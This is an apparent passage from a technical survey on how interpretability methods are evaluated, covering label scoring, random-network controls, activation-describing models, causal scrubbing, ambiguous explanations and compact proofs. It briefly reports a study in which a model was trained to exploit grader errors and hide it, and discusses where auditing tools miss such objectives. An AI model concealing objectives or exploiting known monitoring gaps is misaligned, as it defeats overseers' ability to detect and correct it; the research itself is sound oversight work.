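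Average scores hardly moved, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, which is less than one feature in a pool of roughly 250. A feature's high score on a single draw may therefore be luck. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

### Testing labels on rare features

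Detection tests usually contain a much higher proportion of active examples than ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 of each. In ordinary text, a typical feature may be active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts.

Suppose a scoring model, given a feature's label, flags 95% of the tokens on which the feature is active and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows what happens as the feature becomes rarer.

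| Test material | Active | Inactive | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Text where the feature is active on 1% of tokens | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Text where it is active on 0.01% of tokens | 100 | 999,900 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same label and scoring model. On text where the feature is active on 1% of tokens, about five out of six predicted activations are false, even though the label scored 95% on the balanced test. Someone who used this label to search a model's activity for a dangerous topic would spend most of their time on false alarms.

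A balanced test with 100 inactive examples is too small to measure precisely enough how often a label wrongly flags inactive tokens, although in principle such tests estimate both error rates correctly and readers can combine them with the feature's frequency. If the feature is active on 1% of tokens, 95% of the flags will be right only if the label wrongly flags no more than about one inactive token in 2,000. A label that wrongly flags 3% of inactive tokens would still make no mistakes on 100 inactive examples about one time in twenty, even though only about a quarter of its flags would be right in ordinary text.

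Inactive examples chosen at random are also too easy, because most don't contain "stop" and so cannot show that the broad label is wrong. EleutherAI suggested taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar features. It also tried the reverse test, in which a language model writes new sentences from the label that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of labels, none of these sentences activated it.

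In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues put OpenAI's neuron labels to a strict version of this test. They read each label as claiming that the neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the labels that came with the most confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. (The next section takes up interventions.)

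### Random networks as controls

A score is easier to interpret if one knows what the same procedure produces when there is nothing to find. In 2009, for example, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with standard methods. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. Without it, a test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 50 out of every 1,000 small regions even if none of them responds to anything.

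*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar control, and that one is unusually easy to make. A researcher can replace a network's weights with random numbers, keep the architecture, and rerun the whole analysis. The paper does this with BERT, an older language model from Google. A simple classifier given the activations of a fully randomised copy could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

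Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. At the largest model size, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were near chance only in a further control that replaced every occurrence of a token with new random noise.

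That last result suggests why the random networks did so well. A network with random weights still carries forward the identity of the token it received, so an autoencoder can find features in it that fire on a single word. The label "the word *and*" correctly predicts when such a feature fires. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how many tokens each feature responds to. In the trained networks, the activity of features spread over more tokens in later layers, but in the random ones it didn't, and most features continued to respond mainly to one or a few tokens.

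The labels for the random networks may have been true. Their high scores show that a label can predict when a feature fires without describing anything the network learned. The random control therefore doesn't undermine the claim that a feature fires on "and". But a good fuzzing score is little evidence that training gave the model an internal representation of dishonesty until someone compares that score with a random network's. The problem may be worse in large models, since Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap between trained and random networks in the smallest ones.

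Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B while keeping one part fixed at its random starting values, or close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well on tests that use features to recognise concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and to edit the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

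The loosest of the baselines is only partly random. It lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from where it started, and training adjusts the rest of the autoencoder freely, so some of its features could have become meaningful. This makes the result weaker evidence against feature dictionaries than it first appears. But the comparison does establish that a score of 0.90 is not enough to show that an autoencoder found the directions the network uses, because an autoencoder with little freedom to look for them scored almost the same.

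The right control depends on the claim. To test whether a particular layer computes the sentiment of a review, a researcher would randomise only that layer, or check whether the sentiment was already readable from the layer before it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that beating a random network is a weak test, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all pass it.

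### Models that describe activations

Some newer methods train a language model to describe a network's activations in words, or to answer questions about them, rather than labeling features one at a time. The activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, so the describing model could give a plausible answer based on the prompt and general knowledge, without revealing anything about how the network processed the prompt.

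Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a model needs a network's activations to do well on a standard benchmark. The benchmark asks for facts such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete mentioned in a text. A model trained to read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy across six such tasks, and so did the untrained model, which received only the text and the question. Success on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of access to the network's internal state.

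The group then created a task that nobody could solve from the prompt. They invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The describing model had never seen these facts and could only get them from the target's activations. Neither it nor a second method that needs no training answered any of the questions correctly. When the group taught the facts to the describing model but not to the target, the describing model named the right favourite food 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained the answer. Some of these successes were probably guesses, since each attribute had only a few possible values. In both experiments the describing model seems to have reported its own knowledge.

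These experiments covered models of about 8 billion parameters and two older methods. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained describing models on more varied tasks and reported that these models match or exceed other interpretability methods on auditing tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists invented details, vague answers and reconstruction of the prompt among the method's main problems. The team wrote new training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone and made several smaller changes. The score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

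One result from Bauer and colleagues suggests that activations can add to what the text provides. An oracle was asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. When it received the activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, which is low but better than the original model did when it read the full text. With activations from only the final token, the average dropped to 1.26. Bauer and colleagues concede that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

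Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, have a prediction test built into their training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), one copy of the target model turns an activation into text, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from that text. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried a lot of information about it.

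But this information need not consist of true statements, since a text might help to pick out an activation even if some of its sentences are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a monitoring model try to tell the true account of an activation from alternatives. When the alternatives were accounts of other activations, the model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true account in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

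Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the explanations became more useful for predicting what the model would do but also contained more details that the context didn't support. A score for usefulness alone would have shown only the improvement. Chen proposes training on the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of on one activation, and reports that this keeps the gain in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported details.

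So the newer descriptions carry information from the activations, which a reader could not have assumed from the older benchmarks. But a whole description's success at identifying an activation is very little evidence for any particular sentence in it, such as a claim that the model "suspects it is being tested".

### Spot checks by people

People can also check a random sample of labels themselves. If a fraction p of all labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a reviewer who finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit when no errors are found is 3/n. If the reviewer finds three errors in the 300 labels, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

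A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen feature labels and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of the labels in the dictionary are wrong. At one label a minute, this takes five hours, however large the dictionary is. But in a dictionary of ten million features, an error rate of 1% would mean 100,000 wrong labels. To lower the limit to one in a million, the reviewer would have to check three million labels without finding a mistake, which would take more than 24 working years.

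The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong label. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.25%. A reviewer could easily miss errors like the one in the label "the word *stop*", which fits every excerpt on which the feature fires. To catch such an error, they would need to see texts where the label predicts activity but the feature is inactive, and the usual displays of a feature's strongest examples leave these out.

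A low error rate is also less reassuring if the errors affect the most important features. If 50 of the ten million features are involved in deceiving users, a random sample of 300 has only about a 0.15% chance of containing any of them, so all 50 could have wrong labels without affecting the result. Checking every label that mentions deception would miss the features whose labels wrongly leave it out. It would be better to select features for close inspection by their effects on the model's behaviour, or by how active they are when the model does something harmful, since neither method requires trusting the labels.

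The sample also has to be random. Published examples are often the features with the highest scores, and the results of van der Ben and colleagues suggest that a different draw would have put other features at the top. A reviewer applying the 3/n rule to an untrusted analyst's labels should draw the sample after the analyst has submitted all of them, so that the analyst cannot take more care over the ones the reviewer will check.

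### Networks with planted answers

None of these tests measures how often a method misses something, because nobody has a complete list of what a trained network contains. Researchers can get such a list by building the network themselves. The most direct way is to write a short program and compile it into a transformer's weights, using a tool such as Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023. They then know which component performs each step and can check whether a circuit-finding method returns those components and no others.

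Compiled weights look very different from trained weights. InterpBench, a collection that Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this difference by training each network so that chosen components carry out the steps of a known program, which means the correct explanation is still known. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, is meant for agents that run their own experiments. The agent receives a function that it can only query, writes a description of it, and gets a score for how well the description matches the function. Language-model agents often found the general pattern but missed exceptions that affected only a small part of the input range.

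Feature dictionaries do poorly on tests with planted answers. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They gave each autoencoder the number of directions to find and the number active at once, which nobody knows for a real network. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in real models, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. Those three designs still reproduced the activations well, accounting for about 71% of the variance.

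The fourth design recovered 43%. It had recovered 99.9% in an easier version of the task, which differed only in that all directions were equally common. Anyone who had calibrated it only on the easier version would have concluded that it finds practically everything. Both tests were far simpler than a language model.

Researchers can also plant a fact or an aim in a full-sized language model and ask investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that grades its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

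Bauer and colleagues include a smaller test of this kind in their benchmark, in which an oracle has to name a secret word from the activations of a model trained to conceal it. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Out of 100 secret words, the oracle would therefore name about 18 correctly, name one wrongly and give no accepted answer for the other 81. This rule is useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but much less useful for establishing that a model has no secrets, because a model with nothing to hide would also produce no accepted answer.

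Good results on planted mechanisms may not carry over to learned ones, partly because researchers plant mechanisms that are easy to describe. They choose a secret word, a short program or a one-sentence objective so that they can tell whether an investigator has found it. A mechanism that emerged over the whole of training may have no short description and may share its components with hundreds of others. Planting something through brief extra training could also leave unusually clear traces. Unlike real auditors, the auditors in Anthropic's experiment also knew that there was something to find, so they could keep looking until they found it.

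Failures on planted mechanisms are more informative than successes. A method that cannot recover 3,200 directions in artificial data, even when given their number, is unlikely to do better on a language model, though artificial data may be harder in some respects than real activations. To make successes more informative, an auditing game would have to include models with nothing planted and measure how often investigators report a hidden objective anyway.

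## Causal tests and the problem of several passing explanations

A label can predict a component's activity perfectly even if the network doesn't use that component. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One of its hidden units always equals x + y, but the weight from that unit to the output is zero. The label "sum of the first two numbers" would get a perfect score on any test of prediction, yet deleting the unit would not change the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues raise this problem for probes in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A probe is a small model trained to read a property off a network's activations, and it can find information that has no effect on the network's output.

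Ablation or patching would show that the unit doesn't matter. But when a component does matter, a change in the output doesn't reveal what information it holds. A stricter test requires the explanation to predict how the output will change when the component is altered in a specific way.

### Matching a program to a network

This test requires, as the explanation, a small program with named variables and an alignment that assigns each variable to its own part of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on its variables gives the same output as the corresponding intervention on the network.

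Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes S = x + y, stores it at some location L in a hidden layer, and then adds z. They test this with an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which the hypothesized program predicts the new output. They run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the one from a source input, say (4, 5, 6). In the program, the same change sets S to 4 + 5 = 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In general, for a base (x, y, z) and a source (x′, y′, z′), the network has to output x′ + y′ + z to pass the test.

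The table applies this test to three networks with two hidden units each. All three add correctly, and in each case someone claims that unit 1 holds x + y.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output on (1, 2, 3) with unit 1 taken from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sum in use | x + y | z | unit 1 + unit 2 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Different partial sum | x | y + z | unit 1 + unit 2 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
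| Idle partial sum | x + y | x + y + z | unit 2 | 6 |

Only the first network gives 12, as the hypothesis requires. A probe would find x + y in unit 1 of the third network as easily as in the first, but the swap has no effect in the third.

There are 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million pairs of base and source. A computer can try them all, and then do the same for the location that should hold z. If the network gives the right output every time, this proves the hypothesis for these inputs. With a language model, researchers can try only a sample of pairs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of these pairs on which the network's output matches the program's.

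Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when both contain several quantifiers and negations. The program was a tree that compares matching phrases and combines the results. BERT, which got 88% of a difficult test set right, partly matched simplified versions of the tree, while an older kind of network that got 46% right did not. Partial matches are hard to interpret, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates with a copy of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper tests rival programs that differ in which two numbers they add first.

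A failed test counts against a program only at the location tested. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, researchers must choose which alignments to try and can miss a structure that is there if they choose badly.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, describes a way to test every part of an explanation at once. An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead changes everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and checks that the network still performs as well. It works as follows:

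1. The researcher states the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a step in the explanation and corresponds to one component of the network. The hypothesis treats all other components as irrelevant.
2. A program picks a reference input at random from the dataset and works backwards from the network's output.
3. For each relevant component, the program picks another input at random on which that step of the explanation has the same value as on the reference input. It uses this input to compute the component's activation, and applies the same procedure to the components that feed into it.
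4. For irrelevant components, the program uses activations from any random input.
5. The program measures how well the resulting output fits the right answer for the reference input, repeats this for many reference inputs, and compares the average with the unaltered network's.

In one example, the reference input is (1, 2, 3) and the hypothesis is that unit 1 holds x + y and unit 2 holds z. The program could take unit 1's activation from (3, 0, 8), where x + y is also 3, and unit 2's from (7, 7, 3), where z is also 3. The first network in the table still outputs 6. The second outputs 3 + 10 = 13 and the third outputs 17, so both fail the test.

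Redwood Research prefers resampling to the averages that Wang and colleagues used, because an average can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Resampling replaces an activation with one from a random input, which is realistic but contains no information about the current input.

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A score of 100% matches the intact network's performance, and 0% matches its performance when the right answers are shuffled. A hypothesis about two heads that compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets scored 88%, and a hypothesis about a third head that checks the nesting scored 84%. The two hypotheses together scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis usually scores lower because it allows more activations to be replaced, and in the combined test a single run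 could use activations from 51 inputs.

The method gave a worse result for a well-known explanation of induction heads, which are supposed to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. In a two-layer model, the simple version of this explanation preserved only 35% of the performance. A version with several additions, such as letting the head compare three tokens in a row instead of one, preserved 86%.

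### What a pass licenses

A perfect score would support only the conclusion that, on this dataset, the network does as well on average without the information the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The hypothesis could still name the wrong property. For example, if every sentence with a woman's name also contains "she", causal scrubbing can't distinguish a component that detects the name from one that detects the pronoun.

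Imperfect scores are harder to interpret. A few months after publication, a member of the team admitted not knowing whether scores like 20% and 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right. Buck Shlegeris, who was also on the team and may be the same person, later said the project's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy.

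A circuit can get a perfect score despite large errors if they cancel out in the average. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 3.5 on every sentence, and a proposed circuit's is 5.5 on half of the sentences and 1.5 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 3.5, so it appears completely faithful, although it is wrong by 2 on every sentence. The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% could also mask errors that cancel out. It would be safer to average the absolute errors on each sentence, which gives 2 in this example.

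That remedy doesn't help if errors cancel within a single sentence. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the right name. An explanation that left them out, along with equally strong components that raise the score, could match the network on every sentence. Redwood Research concedes that causal scrubbing can pass incomplete explanations of this sort. It suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. Here the adversary would add the negative name movers and leave out the components that balance them, which would expose the gap. (The next section covers ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.)

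Resampling can also make a network perform better than it did originally. If two noisy terms each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 4. Resampling them separately reduces this to 2. If the noise was harming the network, a hypothesis that omits the correlation between the terms scores better because resampling reduced the noise.

### Many explanations of one small network

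Passing a test would be stronger evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one that also follows the same steps, and they argue that there is only one true account of those steps. Even if there is only one, the tests may not be able to identify it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether they can, using networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations.

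Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first searched for circuits by testing every sub-network and keeping those that still computed XOR without error after the rest of the network was removed. Then they looked for ways to interpret each remaining unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation had to be consistent, meaning that the value read from a unit always equaled the value its gate would compute from the earlier gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

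They also searched in the other direction, starting from algorithms. A network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR. They took two of these and looked for places in the network where every interchange intervention gave the right output. Both formulas passed, with 159 successful alignments in total.

One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is a + b, where the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit is an OR gate. If the threshold is 1.5, it is an AND gate. The activations alone don't determine which threshold is right.

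In further experiments, the number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median rose from 38 interpreted circuits and 8 alignments with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 and 3,700 with five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four, had fewer explanations, which gives some hope that networks that compute more are less ambiguous.

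The evidence from larger networks is limited. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But these layers had only three units each, and the rest of the network was too large to search.

XOR is also an unusually easy function to explain in several ways. Apart from some random noise, it has only four inputs, so there is very little data that could rule an explanation out. And the 85 circuits don't necessarily contradict one another, since it can be true of each of them that it is enough to compute XOR. They conflict only if someone claims of each that it is how the full network computes XOR. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the network, might reject many of those claims. (All these explanations are of a single trained network.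 Differences between repeated training runs come up in the section on replication.)

### When any algorithm can be made to fit

In these small networks, each variable corresponded to particular units. In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers usually allow a more flexible alignment. They apply an alignment map, an invertible transformation of a layer's activations, then swap some of the transformed coordinates and reverse the transformation. The map is usually linear and similar to a rotation. Distributed alignment search trains it to make the interchange interventions succeed as often as possible.

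Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
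- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They also ran one of their trained networks on 1.28 million inputs and found no two inputs that produced the same activations.

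The proof works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. A layer's activations identify the input, so the map can encode the entire input in every coordinate. Suppose the claim is that one coordinate in an adding network holds x + y, and the test swaps in that coordinate's value from (4, 5, 6) while the network processes (1, 2, 3). The coordinates now encode two different inputs, which never happens in normal use. The map can therefore translate this combination into any unused activations, including some from which the network outputs the required 12 (4 + 5 + 3). If the claim were that the coordinate holds only x, a different map could produce the required 9 (4 + 2 + 3). The map is in effect a lookup table, so the test doesn't show how the network adds.

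The paper's abstract says that any network can be matched to any algorithm, but because of the last assumption, the theorem covers only networks that already solve the task. Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like those in the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it outputs the name that should come next. With a flexible map, the interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

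The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, the interventions worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggests the results of the two comparisons become harder to find in later layers. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

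One algorithm, however, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. When the map had to fit only 1,000 training examples, the score on them was over 99%, so the map probably lacked the capacity to fit the full set. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can train one.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

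Researchers could respond by allowing only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table in the proof. The Pythia results give this some support, since only the linear map distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps there but say they can't justify this formally. But some information may not be stored linearly. For example, they cite work which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. People still have to decide whether the restriction is reasonable for a given network, even though a program can enforce it.

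Linear maps don't remove all the ambiguity either. Suppose that unit 1 of an adding network holds x + y + z, unit 2 holds x + y − z, and the output is unit 1. It seems natural to say that the network has already finished adding and ignores unit 2. But half the sum of the two units is x + y, and half their difference is z. If we replace the half-sum with its value from (4, 5, 6) while the network processes (1, 2, 3), unit 1 becomes 9 + 3 = 12, as it would if the network were adding z to the partial sum x + y. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found didn't depend on flexible maps.

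Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. A program can count units, links or gates and choose the explanation with the fewest, but a person has to decide what counts as a single step. Suppose a network computes XOR ("one or the other but not both"). Describing it takes several gates if only AND, OR and NOT are allowed. If XOR is also allowed, one gate describes the whole network, but this simplest explanation is also the least informative. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

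A test on new inputs is easier to automate. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible maps on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data, the scores were low, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. A machine can run this test unaided if the claim specifies which inputs it covers. That condition matters because the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. The test doesn't help with XOR, which has no new inputs to try.

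Another test is whether an explanation helps anyone predict the results of new experiments. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools' descriptions could still have been accurate.

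Finally, people could accept several explanations if those explanations predict the same results for every intervention of interest. The two descriptions of the adding network with x + y + z in unit 1 are the same arithmetic in different coordinates, so they predict the same results for every possible change to its units, and people don't need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

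If two XOR circuits are each claimed to be the network's only route to the answer, the claims imply different results from deleting a unit that belongs to only one circuit. A computer can search for such an intervention and run it, which will show that at least one claim is false. People still have to decide which interventions they care about. Either circuit is good enough for predicting the network's output, but someone who wants to stop a behaviour by deleting a component needs to know which circuit the network relies on.

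## Proof: turning an explanation into a guarantee

Patching and causal scrubbing test an explanation on a sample of inputs, so they can't rule out exceptions among the rest. A proof can cover every input, most simply by running the network on all of them, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. For example, there are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 whole numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which inputs a program can treat together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and proposed judging an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how much that proof guarantees.

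### What the theorem states

The theorems have the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the right answer, f is a score for the network's output, and E is the average over all inputs. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least b.

A program, C, calculates b from the network's weights. A mathematical argument, Q, shows that C never returns a number above the true average score. A person needs to read Q only once, because it holds for every network with the same architecture. Running C on a particular network then completes the proof. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

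A program that returns 0 for every network is valid and very short, but useless. One that tries every input returns the exact accuracy, but may take far too long to run. The interesting programs lie between these extremes.

Researchers use their explanation to design C, but Q has to hold even for networks that the explanation doesn't fit. If a network works differently than they thought, C returns a number that is low but still true. A reader can therefore accept the guarantee without believing the explanation, which matters if the explanation came from an untrusted AI agent.

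However, the guarantee covers only the network's accuracy, not how the network achieves it. Trying every input gives the highest possible b without explaining anything, so the evidence for an explanation is that it makes a proof short as well as strong.

The proofs also have gaps. Q treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave this difference to later work, though they expect that existing methods can handle it. They also only sketch some of the arguments in Q.

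### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points (seeds), each on 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. The trained transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible sequences.

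The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the sequence 10, 50, 52, 30, the head therefore gives about 92% of its attention to 52, about 8% to 50 and almost none to 10 or 30, so 52 gets the highest score.

The explanation also covers what doesn't matter. When the group removed the effect of a number's position on attention, accuracy hardly changed. The last number can also affect the output through a route that bypasses the head, but this route contributes little. The copying is imperfect for numbers up to about 6, which affects few answers because only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7.

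### How the explanation shortens the proof

The first saving is possible because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Take the sequence 20, 30, 50, 10, whose largest number is 50 and last number is 10. Gross and colleagues prove that the network answers correctly on this sequence if it does so on every simpler sequence made from the same numbers, such as 20, 20, 50, 10 and 30, 30, 50, 10. These have the same largest and last numbers, and at most one other. C therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Since order hardly matters, C can also assume the worst order for each combination without weakening the guarantee much.

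The group calls this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) for trying every sequence, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Part of the reduction comes from calculating each component's effects once and storing them in a table.

A shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. A number well below the largest receives little attention, whichever number it is. C can therefore treat all such numbers together and suppose that the head copies the most harmful one. If the network would still answer correctly, it is right about the whole group. C counts the network as wrong whenever another number is close to the largest but not equal to it. C then has to consider only pairs of numbers instead of triples, but the guarantee drops to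 70.2%.

Without one refinement, it would be only 34.9%. Suppose C has to find the lowest possible value of f + g, where both terms depend on a number y. For one value of y, f is 10 and g is −10, and for the other, f is −10 and g is 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −20, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. The refinement moves the part of g that depends only on y into f before taking the minimums, which gives the right answer of 0 here. To know that this will help, someone has to know which number each term mainly depends on.

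C can also simplify the table of how strongly each last number attends to every other number. The table is the product of four matrices, but it is almost entirely a single pattern, "more attention to larger numbers", which is about 620 times as strong as the next. C can use only this pattern and bound the error from leaving out the rest, instead of calculating the full table. This doesn't reduce the number of operations at this size, but it would if there were many more possible values.

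| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. Altogether, Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof.

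The unexplained dimension in the last column measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It is roughly the number of values that C must still calculate because the explanation doesn't supply them. Trying every sequence treats the network as a single table with 2³⁰ entries, one score for each of 64 possible answers to each of 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof replaces this with five small tables with about 12,800 entries in total.

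Reducing the computation matters more for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy.

Sampling is still the better way to estimate average accuracy alone, since testing 10,000 random sequences would give an estimate to within a fraction of a percentage point. But C also establishes which groups of sequences the network gets right without even rare exceptions. A person can therefore recalculate the guarantee if some sequences turn out to be more common than others.

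### Ablation to the worst possible value

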